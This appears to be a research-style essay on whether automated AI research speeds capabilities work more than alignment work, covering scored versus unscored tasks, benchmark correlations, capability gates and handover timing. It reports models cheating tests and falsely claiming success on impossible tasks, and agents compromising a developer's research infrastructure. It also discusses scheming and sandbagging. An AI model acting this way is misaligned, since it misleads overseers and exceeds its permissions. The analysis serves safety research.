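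Training may also change γ. A model that has run thousands of scored experiments might become better at interpreting them, which would make γ negative. Or it might learn to look for loopholes and carry that habit into unscored work. Premise 4 amounts to the claim that γ isn't negative enough to matter, and the economic model can't establish whether that's true.

### How much each field speeds up

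Holmström and Milgrom also considered dividing work between people, so that one does the tasks that are easy to measure and another does the others. Defenders of automation propose a similar split, with AI systems taking over the scored work and people doing the rest.

If AI does the scored share *p* of a field's work *k* times faster, the whole field speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*)

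Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the company has already run into it, because human code review became the constraint once Claude was generating more of the code. With *k* at 10, the formula gives:

| Share of the work that is scored | Speed-up | Ceiling, however fast the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
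| 70% | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |

If 90% of capabilities research and 50% of alignment research were scored, capabilities research would go 5.3 times faster and alignment research 1.8 times faster. These shares are illustrative, but the speedups depend heavily on them. In this example, making the AI faster would hardly help alignment research, which can't go more than twice as fast while half of it is unscored.

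The ceilings already include the benefit of freeing researchers' time, so a defender of the plan can't add that benefit on top. Suppose an alignment project needs 100 person-months, half of it scored. If AI does the scored half without using any human time, the same team can complete two projects with the labour that one used to need. This doubling requires everyone who did the scored work to switch to unscored work. If they stopped working instead, the remaining researchers would finish projects no faster than before.

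### Ways to raise the ceiling

A developer can exceed the ceiling on the speed-up of alignment research by putting more people on the unscored work. To match the 5.3-fold speed-up in capabilities research, it would need about 3.6 times as many people on the unscored half, even if that work sped up in proportion to the number of people doing it.

Those people could come from capabilities research, where automation frees more time. Suppose a company has 80 capabilities researchers and 20 alignment researchers, and AI does all the scored work without using their time. Eight people could then keep capabilities research going at its old pace. If the other 72 joined the alignment researchers, 92 people would be doing the unscored alignment work that used to take half the time of 20, and alignment research would go 9.2 times faster. To get this result, the company would have to give up the whole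 speed-up in capabilities research, and the newcomers would have to be as good at alignment as the specialists.

Freed resources tend to go to whatever work can use them immediately. OpenAI reports that in August 2026 it restricted work on its new Astra model to more secure research environments. The following week, the computing power it allocated to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59.2%, but increased work on other models offset about 85% of the fall. Researchers are less interchangeable than computer chips, but a company that wants freed staff to work on alignment will probably have to assign them to it.

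AI systems could also help people with the unscored work. If they doubled its speed in both fields, alignment research would go 3.3 times as fast as before and capabilities research 7.1 times. The speedup in capabilities research would then be 2.1 times the speedup in alignment research, instead of 2.9 times.

People disagree about how much alignment research can be scored. Leike says his team spends only a small part of its time on decisions that require research taste. If 90% of alignment research were scored, it would speed up as much as capabilities research. But his team works on today's models, whose misbehaviour people can usually recognise. Unscored work will also take up more of a team's time as automation proceeds. In the example, it rises from half of an alignment project's time to 91%. OpenAI likewise expects the least automatable tasks to take a growing share of researchers'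 effort and become the main bottlenecks.

The formula leaves out two factors that have opposite effects. First, more experiments create more results to interpret, so unscored work may grow in absolute terms. The August study of ten alignment failures alone produced 1,601 methods. The second factor is compute, which OpenAI names as another limit on research. Large training runs may slow capabilities research more than small experiments slow alignment research. If capabilities researchers spent 20% of their time waiting for runs that AI couldn't shorten, and 70% on scored work, their speed-up would drop from 5.3 to 2.7.

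### Errors that nobody detects

Help with unscored work is useful only if people can rely on it. Bowkis and colleagues argue that it may be unreliable even when the agents are not scheming. They are concerned that research that looks convincing could lead a developer to conclude wrongly that the next system is safe. They set aside the possibilities that agents sabotage the research or that nobody finds a solution.

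An agent trained on flawed human judgements learns to produce work that people approve of, including work with errors they don't notice. Human scientists miss errors too. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed in the aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light, until experiments and Einstein's theory led them to abandon it. Physicists could correct this mistake because they could keep testing their ideas. In alignment, researchers may discover an error only after a dangerous system has been released.

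Even a set of correct studies can lead to a wrong conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next agent isn't scheming, but all depend on the same theory of how models behave. To see how much this shared dependence can matter, suppose the developer starts out thinking the agent is as likely to be scheming as not. Each study is certain to give a reassuring result if the agent isn't scheming, and has a 50% chance of giving one if it is. If the studies are independent and all ten are reassuring, the probability that the agent is scheming falls to about 0.1%.

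Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case all ten studies would be reassuring whatever the agent was like. The probability of scheming is then

(0.9 × 0.5¹⁰ + 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.5¹⁰ + 0.1 + 1) ≈ 9.2%

A thousand more studies based on the same theory would lower this only to 9.1%. Automated researchers could run them quickly, but the developer would gain far more from one person who noticed the shared assumption and found a way to test it.

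Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in AI research to be harder to catch than those in human research. Training for approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the others. Agents also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. Agents that share weights and training data are likely to share blind spots. Agents can also produce more work than reviewers have time to read. If systems become more capable than people, their correct arguments may be ones that no person can follow.

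The evidence so far is mostly about errors that people caught. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own reports that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. Researchers could recognise these failures because they knew the tasks were impossible. The figures show that models may misreport their work under pressure, but not how often errors survive review or whether human researchers would do better on the same tasks.

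The argument also requires a change to premise 4. AI systems can already write a research plan or interpret an experiment in minutes, so they do speed up unscored work in one sense. The premise should be that they don't speed up unscored work that people have good reason to trust.

### Training agents to do unscored work

Bowkis and colleagues see two possible solutions. One is generalisation, in which developers train agents on tasks that are easier to check and hope that the skill carries over. For example, they might train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, then ask it to design an experiment to test whether a model is honest. The tasks look similar, and both require understanding why models behave as they do. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty well, the agent learns to predict the results of bad tests.

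Optimists point out that models trained mostly on checkable tasks also write well, although no program can score the quality of writing. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people can judge writing reliably, so developers can train for it directly with human feedback. The models' good writing is therefore weak evidence that they will do well on tasks where human judgement fails.

The other option is scalable oversight, which breaks a difficult judgement into parts that people can check. For example, two AI systems might debate a paper until they disagree about only one step, which a person can examine. Some parts will still need judgement, such as how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a large one. Breaking up the problem helps as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole, and researchers don't yet know whether that is true of alignment. Someone also has to combine the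 parts. Existing methods simplify this by treating them as steps in a logical argument, but the parts of a safety assessment are probabilities that depend on one another, like the ten papers above.

Researchers can test both approaches on problems where someone knows the answer. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research projects that finished after a model's training data ends, and giving the model the notes and code from partway through. The model then judges how to continue, and researchers compare its choices with what the original team did and found. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest tasks that only experts can judge, with the experts supplying the answers. If agents trained on scored work did well on these tests, that would be evidence against premise 4, but not conclusive evidence, because people have solved or can judge all of these problems.

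Another of their proposals would reduce how much people have to check. One agent would condense a large body of research into a few new studies, and a second agent would try to predict the original conclusions from those studies alone. The accuracy of its predictions would be the score. This turns part of an unscored task into a scored one, although an accurate summary of mistaken research would also score highly.

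### Feedback that is dangerous to obtain

Better judgement would solve only part of the problem if the decisive evidence is too dangerous to collect, as Griffin fears. That danger is a separate problem from judging fuzzy results, because a task can have an obvious outcome and still be unusable for training.

Griffin concludes that automated alignment research can keep up only if researchers find tasks whose feedback is both fairly safe and fairly direct. If capabilities research has such tasks at every stage of AI systems improving AI systems and alignment research doesn't, automation could fail even if the alignment problem is solvable. He traces disagreement on this point to the questions of how much researchers can learn about superhuman models from experiments on current ones, and how continuous the change from one generation to the next will be.

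Today's systems do provide some direct feedback, because their failures are survivable. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down part of its training system, restored it with more restrictions and raised its standards for evidence of aligned behaviour during training. If each new generation is only slightly more capable than the last, such lessons may carry over. A commenter on Griffin's note is encouraged that AI progress has been rapid but continuous so far, with smaller gaps between models as releases become more frequent. Smaller gaps help unless a system behaves well only while it lacks the opportunity to do serious harm, since even a small increase in capability could give it that opportunity.

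Another commenter warns that someone who manages to check the whole case for a system's safety may still be unable to make the reasoning clear to the government officials and company executives who have to act on it.

### Whether capabilities research has the same problem

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful than Bowkis and colleagues, although he takes the difficulty of evaluation just as seriously. He describes one feedback loop in which AI systems speed up the development of more capable AI systems, and another in which they speed up the work that makes such systems safe. The developer has to keep its most capable system within the range of systems it knows how to make safe, either by extending that range or by holding capability back.

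Suppose, for illustration, that the safe range extends two generations beyond the current system, and that both advance one generation a year. The developer can keep its two-generation lead indefinitely. If automation then speeds up capabilities 5.3 times and alignment 1.8 times, the lead disappears in about seven months. Chen and colleagues describe this kind of outcome when they warn about slower progress in alignment, and Fortune (2026) reports that many safety experts have the same fear about AI systems that build their own successors.

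Carlsmith is somewhat reassured that evaluation problems slow down capabilities research too. Models already cheat on the type of coding task that this research depends on, and a sycophantic model might encourage a company to follow a bad plan for building more capable AI. Developers will therefore have to solve some of these problems before they can fully automate capabilities research. They also have a strong financial incentive to improve evaluation methods, because they want to automate biology, product design and business strategy, where many results are hard to judge.

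He sees several limits to this comfort. A mistake in alignment may be impossible to undo, whereas one in capabilities research may waste a training run. Companies might also automate capabilities research first and the other sciences later, when little time is left for alignment. And some alignment research may be harder to evaluate than anything in those other fields.

To explain the last point, Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. Some work aims only to raise a number. Ordinary experimental science requires more judgement, but people have a good record of evaluating it because they can keep making predictions and testing them. They have a much weaker record with what he calls conceptual research, such as philosophy and forecasting the distant future, which they can evaluate only by thinking and arguing. He classes most current alignment experiments as ordinary experimental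 science, and safety assessments and overall strategy as at least partly conceptual research.

Unscored work includes the judgement used in ordinary science as well as conceptual research. There is no checkable reward for deciding what an experiment means, but further experiments can often correct a wrong interpretation. If Carlsmith is right that AI systems can learn this kind of judgement, automation leaves behind less unscored work than premise 4 suggests.

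Carlsmith also answers premise 4 directly. Automated researchers could run huge numbers of experiments on methods for evaluating AI work, such as debate, the study of models' internal workings, and tests of how training carries over to new tasks. Better methods would then help people judge conceptual research. The agents wouldn't have to be superhuman, because Carlsmith's first goal is a system as good as the best human experts, and work at that level is easier to check than work beyond it.

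This is plausible, but the last step is the weakest. Carlsmith accepts that experiments on evaluation methods are harder in fields like philosophy, where researchers often lack a known answer to compare against. He also doubts that breaking a problem into parts will always be enough, since a large team of untrained people probably couldn't evaluate new work in string theory that way. Some errors are also hard to test for. A person can examine an AI reviewer's claim that a paper depends on a false assumption, but has nothing in particular to check if the reviewer finds nothing wrong.

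### What developers report about their own research

AI companies would be the best place to test premises 1 and 4, and two of them published figures in September 2026. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. In May, agents' total running time had still been below humans' total working time. Agents' success rates on researchers' tasks generally rose between January and July, but people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

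OpenAI also sorted its agents' output into six phases of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. Use grew in all six. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January, while high-level planning still made up a minimal part of the output in August. This fits premise 1, though planning's share may also be small because a plan is much shorter than the code that carries it out. OpenAI calculated the success rates only for tasks whose real outcome it could establish, so they can't test premise 1, and they leave out much of the work that premise 4 is about.

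The other set of figures comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Its R&D Automation Index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement (AL0) to full autonomy (AL5). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that at AL4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic examined internal messages and documents and put 26% of its AI research and development at AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, where AI at least collaborates, and none was at AL5.

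If the 26% had required no human time, that alone would have made the work at most 1.35 times as fast. The actual gain could be larger, because AI also saves time on work it doesn't lead, or smaller, because people still supervise the work it does lead. That supervision is already sparse. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform. An automated system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people looked at about 50 of the most serious cases.

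Neither company gives separate automation figures for alignment and capabilities research. The closest figures are for computing power. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Aditya Soni, Reuters) reports that safety work took about 6% of Anthropic's AI research compute in a sample week in July, and about 12% of the compute for research that AI carried out itself. If the 6% includes AI-run safety work, the share of compute that went to AI-run work was about 2.1 times as high for safety as for other research. One would expect the opposite if agents were useful only for capabilities research.

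These shares measure how Anthropic used its computers in one week, and they are weak evidence of how much the research sped up. Large training runs probably account for much of the compute outside safety, whoever runs them. Anthropic also counted compute as capability work when it served safety and capability equally, which makes the safety figures conservative. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports the company's caveat that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on computing power. Unscored work is probably of that kind, so it would barely show up in these figures even if it were slowing everything else down.

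In Leike's informal poll, managers of alignment teams said they would give up 10 to 25% of their staff to keep their AI tools, which implies that the tools make their teams at least 1.1 to 1.3 times as productive. That is well below the 1.8 in the example, and without the same figure for capabilities teams, we can't tell which field is gaining more.

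## Whether the objection becomes stronger or only changes form

The companies' figures don't yet show which field gains more from automation, so anyone planning a handover has to judge this partly by argument. The older objection is that alignment results are hard to check, and the reply is that programs can already score a lot of alignment research. According to the argument from capability, the reply is correct, but those scores mostly follow capability. This could make the older objection stronger or weaker, or leave it about as strong but move the difficulty elsewhere.

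### The case that the objection becomes stronger

If alignment scores mostly measure capability, the reply fails, because the easily checked part of alignment research is not about alignment. The labour that a company assigned to alignment because of that reply then counts as capabilities work. Suppose a company has 100 AI agents, with 80 on capabilities and 20 on alignment, and three-quarters of what the 20 achieve is really a gain in capability. The true split is then 95 to 5, or 19 to 1 instead of 4 to 1.

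The company could also mistake rising scores for evidence that it is safe to continue. Ren and colleagues point out that a laboratory can do better on alignment benchmarks without becoming any safer. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, a plan for handing safety work over to AIs in a hurry, warns that companies tend to favour building more capable models and may use safety as an excuse. A rising alignment score would give a company that excuse.

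The main objection is that the misdirected labour may add little to what capabilities teams would have done anyway. In the example, the labour on capabilities rises by 19%, from 80 agents to 95. Researchers on the same problem partly duplicate one another's work, so output grows by less than that. If output grows with the square root of labour, the gain is 9%. The capabilities team would also have found some of the same improvements within a few months.

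The real share is probably smaller than in the example. Safety work took about 6% of Anthropic's AI research compute in the week the company sampled. If all of it had gone to capabilities research instead, capabilities compute would have grown by about 6%. The greater harm is to alignment, because the company in the example gets only a quarter of the alignment work it thinks it is funding.

The history of human feedback suggests that a small team can still have a large effect if it finds a better training signal. In that case, its share of the labour is a poor measure of its contribution. The stronger version of the objection is therefore most convincing for research on supervising models and least convincing for work that only fixes a particular kind of misbehaviour.

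### The case that it only changes form

The older objection is based on a distinction between two fields, whereas the newer argument from capability is based on a distinction between two kinds of score, and each field can use either kind. The newer argument adds nothing to the older one for unscored work, because nobody can calculate a correlation with capability without scores.

The two lines suggest different remedies. If alignment research is simply harder, a company can try to compensate by giving it more people and more AI labour, but that won't help if the extra labour goes into raising a score that tracks capability. Changing the score can redirect a whole team without reassigning anyone. A footnote in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* fits this view, because it contrasts getting what you want with getting what you can measure. By that standard, even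 an alignment team is doing capabilities research if it pursues a measurable score for its own sake.

However, the work of choosing a good score has no score of its own. A count of how often a model apologises, for example, might have a low correlation with capability without measuring alignment. In the early stage of automation that Bowkis and colleagues describe, people would also have to decide whether a model has really improved or has only learned to do well on the score. Scoring therefore replaces the difficulty of checking results with the difficulty of checking whether the score is a good target.

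Checking targets takes much less time. Chen and colleagues read about 25 questions and 25 model responses from each benchmark before accepting it for their study of ten alignment failures. With four to six benchmarks per failure, counting the hidden ones, that is 2,000 to 3,000 items, which is manageable for a study that produced 1,601 training methods. But a badly chosen set of benchmarks for one failure would undermine all of that failure's methods, about 160 on average.

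### The case that it becomes weaker

The same facts can also look like good news. If some alignment scores rise with capability, developers will get those improvements without special effort. If AI agents can raise the scores that don't follow capability, as they did in the August study, people can concentrate on the work that isn't scored.

Redwood Research's plan supports part of this. Redwood expects AI companies to put a lot of effort into making models follow instructions on short, easily checked tasks, and to succeed, because customers want such models. If the companies fail, their models will be less useful, which should delay the most dangerous systems. Redwood uses "deference-goodness" to mean improvements in how well AI systems manage the risks from AI, beyond what general capability brings. On this definition, safety researchers only need to make the improvements that general capability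 doesn't bring.

Redwood Research also expects extra thinking, as opposed to extra compute, to help that remaining work more than it helps capabilities research. As AI systems make thinking abundant while compute stays scarce, the effort needed to keep systems trustworthy should therefore shrink relative to the effort needed to make them more capable. Redwood Research has not measured this, and it says the safety effort could be anything from negligible to ten times the capabilities effort.

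The weak point in the hopeful view is that scores may improve too slowly. Suppose a model misbehaves once in 1,000 actions and its successor once in 2,000. If the company uses the successor for ten times as many actions, there will be five times as many incidents. The incidents may also be more serious, because people give more capable systems more important work.

Some scores also get worse as capability increases. Honesty under pressure correlated at about −0.6 with training compute. If that relationship is causal, the score in the earlier linear model is −0.6*C* + 0.8*S*, where *C* is general capability and *S* is the safety-specific part. Each added unit of capability then lowers the score by 0.6, and developers must add 0.75 units of *S* to offset it.

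Automation also needs a steady supply of new tests. Chen and colleagues note that some failures have no benchmark because they are new, or were too minor in weaker models to be worth measuring. Researchers also need to revise existing benchmarks for each model as the tasks become too easy. Other failures may appear only when an agent works for days, and researchers may need many such runs to measure them reliably. In 48 hours, an agent could complete 96 half-hour training runs in sequence, but only one two-day test. The scores that agents can raise quickly may therefore cover a shrinking part of the problem.

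### Two laboratories with the same amount of labour

The three views are easier to compare with an example in which two laboratories start with the same model. Each puts 800 units of AI labour into capabilities research and 100 into alignment research. In both, raising general capability by one standard deviation takes 400 units, and raising the safety-specific part by one standard deviation takes 500.

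The laboratories differ only in the alignment score they try to raise. One uses a quiz about common misconceptions, scored as 0.8*C* + 0.6*S*. The other tests whether a model avoids a forbidden tool, and its score depends only on *S*. Suppose for simplicity that *S* is the same in both tests, and that raising a model's capability causes its quiz score to rise.

The quiz laboratory's alignment team could use its 100 units to add 0.2 to *S*, which would raise the quiz score by 0.12. It could also use them to add 0.25 to *C*, which would raise the score by 0.20. A team that cares only about the score will choose capability. The tool laboratory's team has no such choice, so it adds 0.2 to *S*. These are the total gains, including those from the 800 units of capabilities research:

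| Gain, in standard deviations | Quiz laboratory | Tool laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| General capability | 2.25 | 2.00 |
| Quiz score | 1.80 | 1.72 |
| Forbidden-tool score | 0.00 | 0.20 |

Both laboratories can truthfully report that their alignment work raised its target score by 0.20. An outsider who saw only those reports couldn't tell that one team had done capabilities research.

The quiz laboratory fits the stronger version of the objection, because its alignment labour increased the gain in capability by 12.5%. That figure is probably too high, since raising a quiz score is an indirect way to make a model more capable, and a team that worked on capability directly should achieve more with the same labour.

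The tool laboratory matches the weaker version. It did not try to raise its quiz score, yet it finished only 0.08 points behind the quiz laboratory, which did. Of its 1.72 points on the quiz, 1.60 came from capabilities research it was doing anyway. It also improved on the forbidden-tool test, where the quiz laboratory made no progress.

If each laboratory moves 100 units of labour from capabilities to alignment, the quiz laboratory's results stay the same, because the capabilities team's 700 units and the alignment team's 200 all still go into capability. At the tool laboratory, the gain in capability falls to 1.75 and the gain on the forbidden-tool test doubles to 0.40. If the quiz laboratory had instead moved no one and switched to the score the tool laboratory uses, its results would have matched the tool laboratory's. This is what we would expect if the objection had only changed form.

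All of this assumes that capability causes the quiz score to rise. If the two are correlated only because the companies with the most capable models also did the most safety training, adding capability would not raise the score. The quiz team would have to do safety training, and the tool laboratory would no longer improve its quiz score without working on it. So anyone who claims that work on such a score turns into capabilities research must accept that the score would have risen anyway as models became more capable. The stronger and weaker versions of the objection agree on this, but they differ on how much necessary alignment work lies outside such scores.

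Neither laboratory's agents did any unscored work. Both laboratories still need people to decide, for example, whether a model that avoids a forbidden tool in a test would also avoid one when nobody was watching. The quiz laboratory is in a slightly worse position because it has a more capable model to assess and less evidence about how that model behaves.

### Skills that both fields need

The example suggests that a developer should avoid scores that follow capability, but alignment research needs some skills that are also capabilities, such as finding errors in research. An AI system that is good at this could save a capabilities team from wasting a training run, and could also find the flaw in an argument that the next model is safe. Scores for this skill would probably follow capability closely. A developer that ruled out those scores would give up one of the best ways to deal with the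 undetected errors that worry Bowkis and colleagues.

Redwood Research focuses on the timing of such skills. It wants AI systems to become able to automate safety research earlier, relative to when they become more dangerous, and accepts that some general acceleration may be unavoidable. The skills it wants to bring forward include research on confusing conceptual questions, anticipating safety problems, and making strategic decisions with little feedback. It is less interested in making AI systems more useful in general, since that would clearly speed up AI progress.

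Suppose that each generation of AI systems takes a year to develop, and that dangerous abilities will appear after five generations. Suppose also that AI systems will become good enough at finding errors to take over safety research at the same time. The developer would have no time to use them before the danger arrived. Now suppose special training brings the error-finding skill forward by one generation, but also speeds up capabilities research, so that each generation takes 0.9 years. The skill arrives after 3.6 years and the dangerous abilities after 4.5. The dangerous abilities arrive six months sooner, but the developer has almost eleven months to use AI systems for safety research before then.

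The trade gets worse as the acceleration increases. If each generation took half a year, the dangerous abilities would arrive after two and a half years, and the developer would have six months to use the new skill. Whether that is better than five years without it depends on how much the AI systems can do in six months. Redwood Research suggests that systems about as capable as top human experts might work more than 30 times as fast as people. At that speed, even a short period would be valuable, provided the work didn't have to wait for people to check it.

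A developer can also focus on the kinds of error that capabilities teams would neglect. Companies will train models to find bugs in training code, because bugs cost money and the corrected code soon shows whether the model was right. They have less reason to train a model to notice that ten safety studies all depend on the same doubtful theory, even though safety assessments need that skill.

Researchers could measure this skill by planting flaws in finished studies and counting how many a model finds. Finding 80 of 100 with few false alarms would be useful evidence. But people can plant only the flaws they can think of, and the worst flaws may be ones no reviewer would think of. People would still have to judge the result before relying on it.

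For error-finding, therefore, correlation with capability is a poor guide to what a developer should work on. It is better to consider whether the capabilities team would have done the same work anyway and whether the result makes unscored alignment work more reliable.

### Publishing correlations and choosing targets by them

For most other scores, the correlation is still worth knowing. Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone who introduces a safety benchmark report its correlation with general capability. In the example, outsiders would have seen from this correlation that the quiz laboratory's progress needed a closer look. Calculating it would take little extra work, since developers already run their models on capability benchmarks.

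The figure would often be imprecise. With 20 models, a measured correlation of 0.40 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.05 to 0.72, so the score could be unrelated to capability or follow it closely. Narrowing the interval to 0.1 on either side of the estimate would take about 270 models. Correlations also change as training methods change, so a developer would have to recalculate them regularly.

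Choosing targets by such figures can also select scores that show a low correlation with capability only by chance. Suppose a developer tests 30 candidate scores on 20 models, and each score has a true correlation of 0.4 with capability. About five will show a correlation below 0.2 by chance. If the developer picks those five as its targets, it will wrongly conclude that capability hardly affects them. Testing the chosen scores again on a different set of models would expose most of these mistakes.

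Developers have better data than outsiders do. They save copies of a model at many points during its training, and the later copies are more capable. A developer could run an alignment test on the copies saved before any alignment training, which would all share the same company, training methods and most of the data. A steady rise in the score across these copies would be much better evidence that capability itself raises the score than a correlation between capability and score across finished products. The result would still apply only to that type of model.

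A useful target must also measure something that matters. Redwood Research proposes that developers improve their models using cheap tests and occasionally check the results with more expensive, accurate ones. Chen and colleagues did something similar when they tried their agents' methods in simulated conversations. A developer could keep a score as a target only if it had a low correlation with capability and improvements on it also appeared in the more expensive test. The first condition would exclude the quiz, and the second would exclude a count of apologies.

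### A capability gate that works in both directions

Another option is to check each training method instead of each score. The gate in the August study rejects only methods that lower capability. A developer worried that alignment research adds capability could also reject methods that raise it by more than a set amount, such as 3 percentage points.

The existing test is much too imprecise for this. It requires that the two models' confidence intervals not overlap, so a limit of 3 points at 70% accuracy would take about 3,600 questions per test, far more than the 200 or 300 the study used. Even with 3,600 questions, the gate would detect a true change of 3 points only about half the time, because the measured change is as likely to be below the limit as above it. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 6,100 questions per test.

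Two of the three capability tests in the study don't have that many questions. MMLU has 14,042, but GSM8K's test set has only about 1,300 and IFEval about 500. A developer would have to write new questions or use the existing ones more efficiently.

The most efficient way is to compare the two models question by question. If both get a question right, or both get it wrong, it gives no sign of a change. What matters is the share of questions, *d*, that exactly one of them gets right. To detect a change of size δ 80% of the time, the developer needs roughly *n* questions, where

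*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *d* / δ²

A lightly trained model will probably agree with the original on most questions. If they differ on 10%, detecting a 3-point change takes about 870 questions by the formula. GSM8K has enough, but IFEval still doesn't.

A gate of this kind also lets more methods through when the test is smaller. A developer could correct this by passing a method only if the whole confidence interval for the change in capability lies between −3 and +3 points. A method tested on too few questions would then fail because its interval would be too wide. If the models again differ on 10% of questions, a method that really left capability unchanged would pass about 80% of the time with roughly 1,200 questions. Three separate tests would reject more methods by chance, so the developer would need more questions or have to repeat borderline tests.

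### What the gate would reject

A more precise gate would reject many useful methods, mainly for lowering capability rather than raising it. At least seven of the ten winning methods in the August study lowered IFEval or GSM8K scores by more than 3 points, so the rule against losses would have been enough to reject them. Some of the true losses may be smaller, since the tests were imprecise, and the agents might have found other methods under a stricter rule.

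The upper limit would cause a different problem. Following instructions is part of doing what a user intends, so a method that raised the IFEval score could be good alignment research, but the gate would reject it if the score exceeded the limit. A developer could avoid this by applying the upper limit only to tests of knowledge and mathematics.

A model that doesn't fully use its abilities would be harder to handle. Suppose a model often gives up on difficult questions that it could answer. Training it to keep trying would bring it closer to what its users want, but would also raise its mathematics score. Redwood Research notes that people can't always tell whether an AI system lacked an ability or failed to apply it. An upper limit on capability would rule out some improvements of this kind, along with most training in finding errors.

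The limit also has less benefit than it first appears to. If the gate rejects a method that makes a model much better at mathematics, the agents learn to look for something else, and the company can't count the gain as alignment progress. But its capabilities team can still use the method. The gate won't slow capabilities research unless the company also agrees not to use rejected methods.

A developer could keep the method and adjust the credit instead. If *M* is the alignment score and Δ means the change that a method causes, the credit would be

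Δ*M* − *r*Δ*C*

Here *r* is the effect of capability on the alignment score, which the developer could estimate from saved copies of the model. If *r* is 0.8, a method that raised the alignment score by 0.6 and capability by 0.1 would get a credit of 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.52. A method that raised the score only through capability would get none. This rule still rewards useful methods that slightly raise capability, but it gives agents no reason to avoid adding capability as long as they also improve alignment.

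Small gains could also add up. If a developer applied ten methods one after another, each could raise a capability score by 2.9 points and still pass, for a total gain of 29 points. To catch this, the developer would have to compare the final model with the original as well as check each step.

### Human time and the timing of the handover

None of these measures helps with unscored work, so a handover plan also has to reserve people's time for it. Redwood Research expects designing good behavioural tests to depend on human taste and labour, which AI systems can't easily speed up before they are ready for the handover.

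Reading time depends on how much people let scores decide what they read. Spending an hour on each of the 1,601 short papers that agents wrote in the August study would take one person 40 working weeks. Reading only the three highest-scoring papers for each failure would take less than a week, but a flaw in the scoring could then put the wrong papers at the top. People could also read a random sample of the rest, which would give them some chance of noticing good methods with low scores.

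A company can hand over some tasks to AI systems and keep others. Redwood Research describes an arrangement in which AI systems do part of the work on their own while people make the strategic decisions, until later systems are good enough to take those over. This fits the view that the objection has only changed form, because the company would decide whether to hand over each task based on how well it could check the results. The arrangement may not last long, since people could soon become too slow to keep up with the systems.

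If the objection has become stronger, the natural response is to delay the full handover, but this helps only if capability progress is delayed too. Redwood Research would welcome slower capabilities research that left more time to prepare. It thinks it would be a mistake to keep making models more capable while putting off the handover, because more capable models are harder to oversee and more likely to be scheming. It therefore favours handing over to systems only slightly more capable than the work requires. The quiz laboratory would struggle to use such a delay well, because its alignment team would keep raising capability.

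Redwood Research is fairly optimistic about how much time the AI systems themselves would need. It guesses that systems that were good enough at the start would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with a lead of about a month over outside threats such as rival projects. But it doubts that developers will know at the time how long a lead they need. The estimate also assumes that the first systems are already trustworthy on tasks that people can't check, an assumption that the older objection calls into question.

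Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, proposes a much longer delay. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he argues for a verified agreement between the United States and China. It would prohibit very rapid progress driven by automated AI research, so that superintelligence arrived around 2040 instead of within a few years. This would directly limit the difference in speed between capability and alignment research, whatever scores the alignment teams used.

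Kokotajlo's plan would also require the operators of data centres that train the most advanced models to publish their training methods and alignment techniques. Outsiders could then measure how much an alignment method adds to capability. Publishing a method that leaves capability unchanged would only help other developers make their models better behaved, but if the method also makes models more capable, every competitor gets that gain too. An agreement that slowed all of them down would make this less of a problem, but without one, a company that published such a method would help its rivals go faster.
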